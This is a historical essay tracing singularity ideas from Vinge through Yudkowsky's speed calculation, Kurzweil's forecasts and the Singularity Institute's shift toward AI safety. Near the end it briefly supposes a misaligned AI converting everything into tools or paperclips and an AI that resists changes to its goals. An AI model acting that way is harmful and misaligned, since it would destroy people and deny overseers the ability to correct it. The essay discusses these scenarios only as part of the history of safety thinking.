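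His wider window runs to the end of 2030. As of December 2026, AI systems outperform leading experts at some demanding intellectual work, including parts of mathematics. Vinge's later definition of the singularity requires creatures that surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension, and AI has not reached that point. Both of Good's dates passed without anything close to an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge chose his outer date 37 years in advance, based on little more than a hardware trend, and it could still turn out to be right.

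### Yudkowsky's speed calculation

By the mid-1990s people were discussing Vinge's idea on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, including death. In November 1996 Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, used the list to announce his essay "Staring into the Singularity". It was meant to stress "the utter incomprehensibility" of beings smarter than human, but its best-known passage is the calculation at the start, which concerns a speed explosion and does not require anyone to become smarter.

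The steps are the same as in Chalmers's later example. AI programs as capable as human researchers take over the improvement of the computers they run on. Each doubling of speed still needs two years of work, but these are now subjective years, the time that passes for the programs themselves. In total the doublings take

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and the speed then becomes infinite. The four years follow from the two, since a series in which each term is half the one before adds up to twice its first term. With the 18-month doubling time that people often quoted for Moore's law, the answer would be three years.

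The calculation treats each doubling as a single upgrade at the end of a period of work. If the programs moved to faster hardware continuously as they improved it, their speed s would follow ds/dt = (ln 2 / 2)s². This growth is hyperbolic and reaches infinity after 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 years. Hutter traces the underlying argument to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who published a version in 1985. Hutter remarks that if the reasoning is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration instead of the slowdown most people expect.

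The result depends on several assumptions, including that every doubling takes the same amount of thought. If each doubling instead needs f times as much as the one before, the total time is 4/(2 − f) years, as long as f is less than 2. It is 4 years when f is 1, 8 years when f is 1.5, and 40 years when f is 1.9. When f is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years, as it did when people were doing the work, and there is no singularity.

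Another assumption is that only thinking takes time. By the 20th doubling, the programs are running about a million times faster than at the start, and two minutes remain before the four years are up. In the next minute they would have to design, manufacture and install another generation of chips. If even a tenth of the original two years went into factory work that did not speed up, no doubling could take less than about ten weeks. Growth would then become exponential, with speed increasing about 32-fold a year, which would still transform the world.

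The calculation also assumes that a steady doubling in "computing speed" makes each mind think faster. Leitl (1996) objected on the list that progress was already saturating, because processors were hardly getting faster at fetching data from memory. But the clock speeds of ordinary processors kept rising until the mid-2000s, when they stalled at a few billion cycles per second. Most later gains came from using many processors in parallel. Parallel hardware can run more minds, or larger ones, but it does not necessarily let a single mind finish a long chain of reasoning sooner.

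Robin Hanson (1996), who later became an economist, made a different objection: "Computer power does not equal smartness." He also asked for a more detailed argument for the doublings. Another subscriber replied (1996) that it doesn't have to, because once programs are as intelligent as people, more speed alone is enough to bring about the singularity. The reply is correct about the arithmetic, but the result is then only what Vinge calls weak superhumanity, a mind that is faster than a person's but no smarter. Hutter adds that if someone speeds up a whole simulated world evenly, its inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. They have more time but are no cleverer than before.

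By September 1998 Yudkowsky was describing the calculation as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario. He conceded that nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities and doubling time as people. But he still called it a "pessimistic projection", because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence. The calculation was meant to show that once minds can speed up their own progress, the human pace of history is no longer a guide to what follows. That conclusion requires much weaker assumptions than infinite speed does, and most of the objections don't refute it.

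A version of the essay that Papworth quoted in a 2005 blog post gave 2021 as the year computing speeds would match the brain's raw processing power. Hutter cites a common estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, and a Japanese supercomputer had already passed the upper figure in 2011. Human-level AI did not follow at once. Vinge had predicted in 1993 that the software would be tricky and would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain. Yudkowsky's website now describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

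### The fastest moment and the Spike

The Extropians defined the singularity as the time when progress is faster than it ever was before or ever will be again. In *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, Eder and McCluskey start from a loop like von Foerster's, in which population and technology speed each other up. They expect this acceleration to fade as technology approaches physical limits like the speed of light, so progress must peak at some time in between. They call this peak the singularity because it happens only once. Their definition requires neither infinite speed nor unpredictability.

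On a graph, this is the steepest part of an S-shaped curve. If the curve is symmetrical, the steepest point comes halfway to the ceiling. The definition makes sense on a finite planet, but it also means a singularity is almost certain, since anything that rises and eventually levels off must rise fastest at some time, even if nobody's life changes much. World population passed its fastest percentage growth in the late 1960s, and hardly anyone noticed at the time. People could identify the moment of fastest progress only by looking back.

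Eder and McCluskey contrast this with Vinge's singularity, which they describe as the horizon beyond which we can say nothing useful. They argue that we should expect such a horizon to move forward as time passes, as a real horizon does when we walk towards it. This is a fair point about ordinary foresight, but it applies less well to Vinge's own argument, which ties the horizon to a particular event, the creation of a greater mind. Waiting does not push that event further away. The Extropians did not all use the same definition. In a glossary of the movement's vocabulary, More (2001), a co-founder of its magazine, defined the singularity as a time of enormously accelerated development beyond which "nothing" can "reliably be conceived", and credited Vinge.

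The FAQ gives about 2035 as the most common guess for the near edge of the singularity, and supports it with a calculation from 1998. It puts the brain's capacity at 10¹⁷ bits per second, from 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing up to 1,000 times a second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, an employer could buy about 100 personal computers, with a combined capacity of 2 × 10¹² bits per second. The brain was therefore ahead by a factor of 50,000, and a doubling every two years would close the gap in about 32 years, or by 2030. Including price in the comparison is sensible, because a machine that costs more than an engineer won't replace many engineers. Like most such estimates from the period, the calculation leaves out the problem of writing the software.

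The Australian writer Damien Broderick wanted a name for the singularity that sounded less like physics. Broderick (1996) told the Extropians that his forthcoming book would be called *The Spike*, which was shorter and easier for non-mathematicians. The name refers to the steep upward curve on a graph of progress. In the book, published in 1997, he expected the upheaval "around 2050, or maybe even 2030".

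Broderick's list of possible paths is broader than Vinge's. Some lead to no spike, because a catastrophe intervenes or progress stays steady. Others lead to one through human-level AI that soon improves itself, people who augment their own brains, uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), or groups whose members think together over the internet. Genetics might also lead to a spike by extending life and enhancing abilities, and nanotechnology might do so by giving people machines that assemble almost any object from atoms.

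The last of these departs from Vinge's meaning of the word. Assemblers could overturn the economy even if no mind became more intelligent, and Vinge would have counted that as the glut of technical riches he had distinguished from the singularity. By the end of the 1990s, someone who said the singularity was coming might have meant greater minds, faster minds, the steepest part of a curve, or a technology that made goods nearly free, and evidence for one of these predictions did not necessarily support the others.

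### Three futures without a singularity

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk given in February 2007, Vinge (2007) said he still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the near future. But the talk was part of a series on long-term thinking, and he could say nothing about events after the singularity because they were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He therefore described what might happen without it.

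All of Vinge's alternatives to the singularity begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software. Large automation projects fail more and more spectacularly. Buyers see no reason to pay for faster chips that no one can exploit, so manufacturers slow development and Moore's law ends, perhaps well before chips reach any physical limit. Vinge imagines elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes in 2040, asking where the singularity is. In reality, AI software has become a main reason for buying the most advanced chips, and AI now writes a good deal of software.

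From there, Vinge saw three ways the rest of history might go. In "A Return to MADness", the nuclear powers go back to mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring an attack by threatening to annihilate the attacker. He thought people had forgotten how narrowly the world avoided nuclear war between 1970 and 1990, when tens of thousands of weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without any conscious political decision. Environmental stress could make a second standoff of this kind more dangerous.

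"The Golden Age" is the hopeful future. Population falls peacefully, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and people live long enough to care personally about what happens in 500 years. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses, because of natural disasters or its own technology, and then recovers. Vinge feared that this was much more plausible than the Golden Age. He said that nobody knew how deep such collapses would be or how long recovery would take, but that the worst could kill everyone.

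Humanity has only one history to learn from, so it can't compare outcomes as doctors compare thousands of patients. Vinge proposed building self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, which would make people harder to wipe out and in time provide other histories to study. Sending a kilogram into low orbit then cost $5,000 to $10,000, and he urged his audience to reject any major programme for putting people in space that did not first aim to cut that cost at least tenfold.

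## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, 1999 to 2005

Ray Kurzweil argued that progress in computing would continue after Moore's law ends, unlike in Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams", where both end together. He expected that when engineers can't shrink transistors any further, they will switch to another kind of hardware, as they have several times before. He called the general principle the law of accelerating returns and set it out in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He used it to predict human-level AI by 2029 and, later, to predict a singularity in 2045.

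Kurzweil had built machines that read printed text aloud and recognised speech. In *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), he recalls that he came to believe most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, and so began to model how fast the technologies he depended on were improving.

### How returns accelerate

The argument in Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) relies on two feedback loops. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better tools help them make still better ones faster. And as computing gets cheaper, people spend more on it, which pays for more research.

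Kurzweil turns these loops into a small model. V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, so V = C₁W, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, so dW/dt = C₂V. Together these give dW/dt = C₁C₂W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. To include the second loop, Kurzweil multiplies the right-hand side by N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. The growth rate then rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but stays finite at every date.

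The model is sensitive to its first assumption. If V rose as W^1.1, growth would be hyperbolic. If good ideas became harder to find, so that V rose more slowly than W, the first loop alone would produce slower than exponential growth. Kurzweil calls his version conservative because separate innovations tend to multiply each other's effects, but he does not measure the relationship between V and W.

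Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means that growth was faster than exponential. The number of calculations doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the data implies a doubling time of about eight months by 2045.

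The graph starts long before Moore's law and covers electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth is slow at first, then rapid, then levels off as the technology nears its limit. The approaching limit gives researchers a reason to develop a replacement, which begins the next S-curve. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to replace them.

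Kurzweil found similar curves for memory, communications and DNA sequencing. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome, and many doubted they could finish in 15 years. But going from a ten-thousandth to the whole takes only about 13 doublings, and they finished slightly early. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees such curves everywhere.

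Kurzweil then extends the law to all technology and to biological evolution. He estimates that the overall rate of progress, which he measures by the time between fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 20,460 years of progress, at the pace of 2000, for the twenty-first century. His often-repeated figure of 20,000 years comes from this calculation.

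The law is much more convincing for computing than for the history of life. A larger asteroid or a deadlier Black Death could have delayed some milestones by centuries or millions of years, and the feedback loops would not have made up the time. In computing, many competing companies worked towards the same goal, and the trend continued through several changes of hardware, a depression and two world wars.

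Kurzweil's singularity is mainly a claim about accelerating change, but it includes an intelligence explosion. Good saw that feedback loop as a break with everything before it, whereas Kurzweil thinks it lets a long-running acceleration continue once progress becomes too fast for human minds to sustain. He also expects people to merge with the machines, so that the resulting civilisation is still human.

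### How he derived 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his dates for human-level AI on an estimate of the brain's capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the 1999 book he expected a $4,000 computer to match this by 2019. The 2001 essay gave 2023 for a $1,000 machine. By 2005 he was using the rounder figure of 10¹⁶ and had moved the date for a $1,000 machine to 2020.

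Kurzweil argued that errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter. If computing power doubles every year, needing 100 times more of it delays the date by less than seven years. If it doubles every two years, however, the delay is more than 13 years.

Kurzweil agreed with his critics that hardware is "a necessary but not sufficient condition". For the software, he proposed copying the brain's methods. In a Q&A about the 2005 book, he said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that researchers had already modelled about two dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and, a few years later, a computer that could pass the Turing test, in which judges hold a conversation and try to tell the machine from a person. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass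 the test by 2029.

The singularity comes later because Kurzweil ties it to the capacity of the whole human race. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil estimates the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and assumes that the world will spend a trillion dollars a year on computing.

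| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| New capacity built each year | 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | 1 to 1,000 times | a billion times |

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he judged that the change would be profound enough by the mid-2040s but not by the early 2030s. AI Impacts finds no reason to set the threshold at a billion. Producing machines equal to every human brain on Earth in a single year already seems disruptive. The billion makes more sense as an upper limit, a point by which something drastic should have happened.

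The date also depends on the doubling time continuing to shrink. Between the two columns of the table, the computing that $1,000 buys has to double 20 to 30 times in about 14 years, or once every six to eight months. If it doubled once a year instead, the same growth would take until the 2050s or early 2060s.

The step from hardware to software is even weaker. Kurzweil shows that brain scans and databases are growing exponentially, but understanding may not grow as fast as the data. AI Impacts points out that he never measures software progress in years and compares it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't show that the two will arrive at the same time.

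Kurzweil answered that the brain must be simpler than it looks. In a blog post quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he wrote that its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes, "a level of complexity we can handle". But a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand. The 50 million bytes are also at best a limit on part of the problem, because the genome works only inside a living cell and much of what an adult brain can do comes from experience.

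### Modis and the milestones

For the longer history, Kurzweil plotted major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, by how long ago they happened and how soon the next one followed. On logarithmic scales they fall close to a straight line, with the gaps shrinking from billions of years to about a decade. To answer the charge that he had picked events to fit, he combined 15 lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same line.

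The physicist Theodore Modis, who had collected these lists for his own work, became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) admits that the data are poor. Only 12 of the 15 lists were independent. One came without dates, so Modis supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some entries came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Only Sagan's list gave dates from the Big Bang to the twentieth century.

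Modis grouped the 302 events into 28 milestones. He assumed that all were equally important and that a milestone's importance is the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means more change. He then fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate along an S-curve. They agree closely about the past but give very different dates for the next milestones:

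| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |

On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is a little less than half the previous one, so infinitely many milestones fit into a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's series. That time ends in about 2022. Modis wrote in 2012 that the first of the three milestones was already overdue. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he said that none of the three had appeared and that the milestone of 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

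The exponential forecast was clearly wrong if taken literally, since change did not become infinite in 2022. Whether any milestone appeared is less clear, because Modis has no rule for deciding what counts as one. Someone else might have counted the smartphone, gene editing or the neural networks that transformed AI after 2012. Scientific American mentions another physicist, Jonathan Huebner, who concluded that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure.

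Modis also raised the more basic possibility that there is no acceleration to explain. People remember recent events better than distant ones and give them more weight. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. If events seem less important the older they are, milestones will appear to cluster near the present whenever the list is made. Combining 15 lists averages out the compilers' individual quirks but not this bias, which they share because they all lived at about the same time.

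Modis also argues that every exponential in nature is the beginning of an S-curve. In the simplest S-curve, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to how much growth remains before the ceiling. He calculates that an S-curve becomes clearly distinguishable from an exponential at about 13% of its ceiling, when it can still grow roughly sevenfold. He thought the trends that Kurzweil described as about to explode were near this point.

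Kurzweil replied that only individual technologies level off, and that a new one then takes over. Modis answered that a chain of small S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. This must be true eventually, but the physical limit Kurzweil accepts is so high that levelling off might make no difference before 2045.

The dispute is therefore about the height of the ceiling, which is very hard to estimate from the early part of an S-curve, as Modis's own examples show. His curve for world population in the twentieth century levels off below ten billion, while his curve for the past two thousand years rises to 1,750 billion. In 2005 he expected internet use to stop at 72% of Americans and, for at least a decade, at about a third of people outside the United States and Europe. More than 90% of Americans now use it, as do about two-thirds of people worldwide. In 2012 he expected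 transistor counts to rise less than eightfold before levelling off in the late 2020s. Nvidia's largest graphics processors went from about 7 billion transistors that year to 80 billion in 2022.

### The record on computing

The transistor count of those processors doubled about every three years instead of every two. Moore's law had slowed, but it did not come to the clear end that Kurzweil had forecast for 2019. Manufacturers now stack some memory and processor chips in layers, but carbon nanotubes have not replaced silicon.

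The price of computing fell more slowly than Kurzweil expected. A blog post, *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), compared his forecast for that year with an expensive Apple desktop computer and found the forecast about a thousand times too high. Graphics processors are a fairer test. Nvidia's fastest consumer card of late 2022 cost $1,600 and performed about 8 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second, so $1,000 bought about 5 × 10¹³. Kurzweil's essay had forecast 400 times as much for 2023. Measured by the less precise arithmetic common in AI, the forecast was about 50 times too high.

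This is still about 20,000 times the value that Kurzweil's formula gives for 2000, or a doubling every 19 months. With low-precision arithmetic, the doubling time is about 16 months. Exponential growth continued, as he said it would, but the doubling time did not shrink. At these rates, $1,000 would not buy the 10²⁶ calculations per second in his argument for 2045 until the 2070s or 2080s. Spending could rise faster than he assumed and bring the date forward, but his original calculation no longer supports 2045.

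### The record on everything else

Kurzweil's books contain hundreds of other forecasts. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the forecasts for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers whether each had come true by 2011. They rated 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group, recruited through another website and working under looser conditions, gave figures of 30% and 57% respectively. Kurzweil's own reviews had counted 102 of 108 forecasts as correct, and 127 of 147.

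In 2020, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements that the same book had made about 2019. They rated about a quarter as true or weakly true and almost two-thirds as false or weakly false. They were unanimous on five statements, all about virtual reality or lifelike projections of people, and rated all five false. Kurzweil had also expected computers to "disappear" by 2009, with glasses and contact lenses writing displays directly onto the retina. The volunteers gave him much more credit for predicting that privacy would remain a major political issue despite nearly unbreakable encryption.

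These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult each forecast was. The forecast that "local roads will still be mostly conventional" counts as much as the forecast of intelligent motorways. Many of the statements are specific, so even 30% may be better than most people would have managed in 1999. But the audits show that Kurzweil judges his own record far too kindly, and that he often assumed people would adopt a technology as soon as it was possible. For example, his forecast that most meetings would take place remotely was false in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

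### The 2029 date in December 2026

*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's forecast dates of 2029 and 2045. He now puts the brain's likely maximum at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure. By this estimate, the graphics card of 2022 roughly matches a brain, but lowering the target afterwards doesn't make the earlier forecasts correct. He has also scaled back his forecast for 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical chapter on his ideas, quotes his earlier claim that merging with machines would multiply human intelligence "a billion fold", whereas the new book says a millionfold.

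Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 now looks much more plausible than his reasoning for it. Neuroscientists have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's whole brain, but nobody has the working model of the human brain that he expected by now. AI advanced mainly because researchers trained large neural networks on text. Kurzweil had suggested something similar in 2001, that neural networks could learn to understand language and then read all of the world's literature, but he considered copying the brain the "most compelling" route.

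When Kurzweil first gave the date of 2029, it was earlier than most experts thought plausible. Current forecasts for AI that can match the best human researchers range from 2027 to about 2040, so 2029 is now an ordinary guess. Whether he is right may depend on which of his definitions people use. The Turing test requires only conversation, but in the 2001 essay he included creativity, responding appropriately to emotion and "physically moving through the world" in human-level intelligence. Machines are still much further behind people at physical work than at mathematics or programming.

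## The Singularity Institute and its three schools, 2000 to 2008

Yudkowsky was trying to cause a singularity while Kurzweil was forecasting one. In March 1999 he started a mailing list for Singularitarians, a word that had previously meant people who expect a singularity. According to the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians* (1999), members wanted to bring it about "as fast as possible", and general debate about the future was not allowed. That June Yudkowsky wrote that Singularitarians see as goals what futurists see as possibilities.

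### A deadline of 2010

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity*, a strategy with a target date of 2010 and a preferred date of 2005. He did not consider these the most likely dates. He expected nanotechnology to produce weapons that could destroy all intelligent life in the solar system, and wanted a mind smarter than any human to exist before then, with enough power to prevent the catastrophe.

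The plan was to write a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but can redesign itself to become more intelligent, then use that intelligence to redesign itself again. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any single team to write, so he wanted volunteers to develop the basic architecture as open-source software. Companies would then build an industry on it, starting with tools that help programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. He was right that programming would suit AI, though the industry appeared about twenty years later than he hoped. He also wanted Singularitarians to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade any regulations that passed.

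All this required a non-profit to raise money and employ researchers. Yudkowsky, then 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Within weeks he had marked large parts of the plan as obsolete, because he now thought a small private team could write the seed AI. In January 2001 he wrote that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. A reader promptly asked where the design, the funding and the staffing plan were.

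The institute became a tax-exempt charity that spring. In a notice included in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001), it gave its long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity". It began work on a programming language for the project in July 2001 and cancelled the language in 2003. It never built a seed AI, and the nanotechnological war on which the deadline was based did not happen.

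### From speed to safety

The founders were in a hurry partly because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality, as the institute, now called MIRI, recalled in a strategy update (MIRI, 2024). If that is true, nobody has to decide what a superintelligence should want, because it will work out what is right better than its designers could. Delaying it would then only prolong avoidable danger.

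The institute discussed safety almost from the start. In June 2001 it published Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for benevolent AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, defines a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. But Yudkowsky still regarded this work as a precaution. In his 2008 blog post *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2001 he wasn't sure a superintelligence could have a goal as pointless as turning everything within reach into paperclips.

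He changed his mind in about 2002, while trying to write a science fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without any thought. He compared it with human intelligence and natural selection, and noticed that all three push the future into a small part of the range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

An AI of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a ranking of those outcomes. It takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked outcome it can reach. Changing the ranking changes which outcome it pursues but doesn't make it less capable, so intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals. Yudkowsky later concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity by converting everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs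 to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, another post from 2008, Yudkowsky describes what he decided to do about it. He had often argued that a project that delays for the sake of safety will lose to one that doesn't. He now thought this was irrelevant, because even the most careful team could build a machine that kills everyone if the team made a mistake. He concluded that he should stop until he knew how to proceed safely, even though admitting "I'm not ready to write code" meant losing status among AI researchers.

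Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that solving Friendliness would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on doing it first would be unlikely to win the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve the problem without a concrete design to study. Another commenter replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Both could be right, in which case a careful project also needs some way to influence the careless ones.

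The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already raised this problem. His *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) called the institute's neglect of politics a fundamental error. *Creating Friendly AI* had dismissed regulation, arguing that any rules Congress adopted would probably be "completely unworkable". MIRI has since come much closer to Hibbard's view. Its 2024 strategy prioritizes persuading governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

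In *The SIAI Voice*, the institute's first bulletin, Emerson (2004) announced a formal rule that the institute would not start any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proved that the result would be good for humanity as a whole. An existential risk is a danger that could end intelligent life from Earth or permanently destroy its potential. The institute still hoped to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence, an enormous ambition for an organisation whose development team had two confirmed members. Donors had given about $9,000 in March and April, and the institute was looking for matching funds to pay Yudkowsky a subsistence salary.

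The theory of what Friendliness should aim at was also changing quickly. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, and act where those wishes agree. He joked in the introduction that the text would stay current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, and added in an update that the insight had taken two days.

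### The institute's definition

The 2004 bulletin defines the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". It lists AI, brain-computer interfaces, genetic engineering and computer emulation of scanned brains as ways to get there. The institute chose AI because it expected AI to arrive before brain-computer interfaces, and because a small organisation could do more to advance it.

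This definition refers to an event instead of a date or a curve, so it avoids most of the trouble with infinities. But it leaves out almost everything that makes the event important. It doesn't require a feedback loop, faster progress or an unpredictable future, and it doesn't specify the new mind's goals. If genetic engineers produced a child slightly more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, that would count as a singularity even if technology advanced exactly as before. The definition also gives no way to classify a mind that is far better than people at some things and worse at others, as chess computers already were in 2004.

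Nova, in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, a blog post from April 2004, quotes a passage from the institute's website that explains the name by analogy with the centre of a black hole. The passage then describes an effect that "snowballs" as smart minds create smarter ones. These two ideas are the event horizon and the intelligence explosion, but a reader could easily have taken them for a single claim. The institute also still described itself there as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", although its research had turned to safety.

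### The Singularity Summits

The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. That winter the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations, and he joined its board of advisers in February 2006. Three months later Stanford University hosted the first Singularity Summit. In an email to Fight Aging! (*The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*), Emerson, the institute's executive director, insisted that this was a Stanford event and that the institute was only a co-sponsor. But MIRI's *Singularity Summit* names MIRI, Kurzweil and Thiel as the founders. The Summit ran every year until 2012 and regularly drew more than 800 people.

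The first Singularity Summit had about 1,800 free seats, according to Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006). The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* includes Kurzweil's talk on whether the takeoff will be hard or soft, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's on existential risks, and the novelist Cory Doctorow's "Singularity or Dark Age?". The environmentalist Bill McKibben was also on the programme.

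The organisers defined the singularity as the point after which present models of the future stop being reliable, following the creation of strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence. They were still using this definition in 2009, when IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, quoted it. So the institute was advertising its conference with the event horizon idea, while its research was about the intelligence explosion and its most famous speaker was the leading advocate of accelerating change.

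### Three schools

Yudkowsky (2007) published his essay on the three schools in September 2007, the month of the second Summit. He was annoyed that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". For each school he gave a fairly modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI and other technologies will arrive. | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
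| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be weirder than most science fiction. | Predicting a smarter mind requires being at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still, which closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs away and rapidly creates superintelligence before it reaches physical limits. | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

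Smart is a futurist, and Toffler wrote *Future Shock*, a 1970 bestseller about people's difficulty in keeping up with change.

Yudkowsky compares the strong form of the intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement leads to only 0.9 others, the process dies out after ten in total. If each leads to 1.1, the hundredth round alone contains almost 14,000. A small difference around 1 therefore determines whether there is an explosion. The argument depends just as much on the improvements being of similar size, a premise that Good had left out and for which the essay offers no evidence.

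The three schools' core claims are consistent and support one another. If technology accelerates, people are likely to build smarter-than-human minds sooner than intuition suggests. Those minds would make the future stranger, as the event horizon school expects. They would also be better at inventing things, including better minds, which would add to the acceleration.

The strong claims are harder to combine. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts would double 46 times between 2007 and 2099, multiplying them by about 70 trillion. But if human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicts, 35 of those doublings come afterwards. The forecaster is therefore assuming that minds much smarter than ours will improve chips at the same pace as human engineers. The strong intelligence explosion claim implies a much faster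 pace, since transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Under the strong event horizon claim, nobody can know the pace.

Kurzweil has a partial answer, since he relies on machine intelligence to keep his curve going. But he still has to explain why the curve would stay smooth if machines took over all the research from humans.

The event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict, although the essay doesn't say so explicitly. If the future after smarter minds is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that they will improve themselves, let alone how fast. Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's own research programme, would make no sense either, because it depends on predicting that a mind with certain goals will behave better than one without them.

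### What each school recommends

Each strong claim leads to different advice. If technologies arrive on a predictable schedule, it makes sense to forecast and prepare. A company can design a product for the chips expected in five years, and a government can begin changing the law before a technology is ready. Under this view, no single laboratory matters much, because if one fails, another will keep the trend going.

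Someone who accepts the strong event horizon claim must also accept that they cannot know what follows the creation of greater minds. They may have reasons to delay that creation, or to enjoy the time before it, but they have no reason to prefer one design to another. Vinge did not go that far, since he thought people could still choose better or worse initial conditions.

The intelligence explosion makes the period before the first self-improving AI decisive, because an AI that can foresee the effects of rewriting itself will tend to keep its original goals. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die and knows what he would do after taking it. The goals of the first mind to improve itself might therefore determine the whole future, and people would have to get them right in advance.

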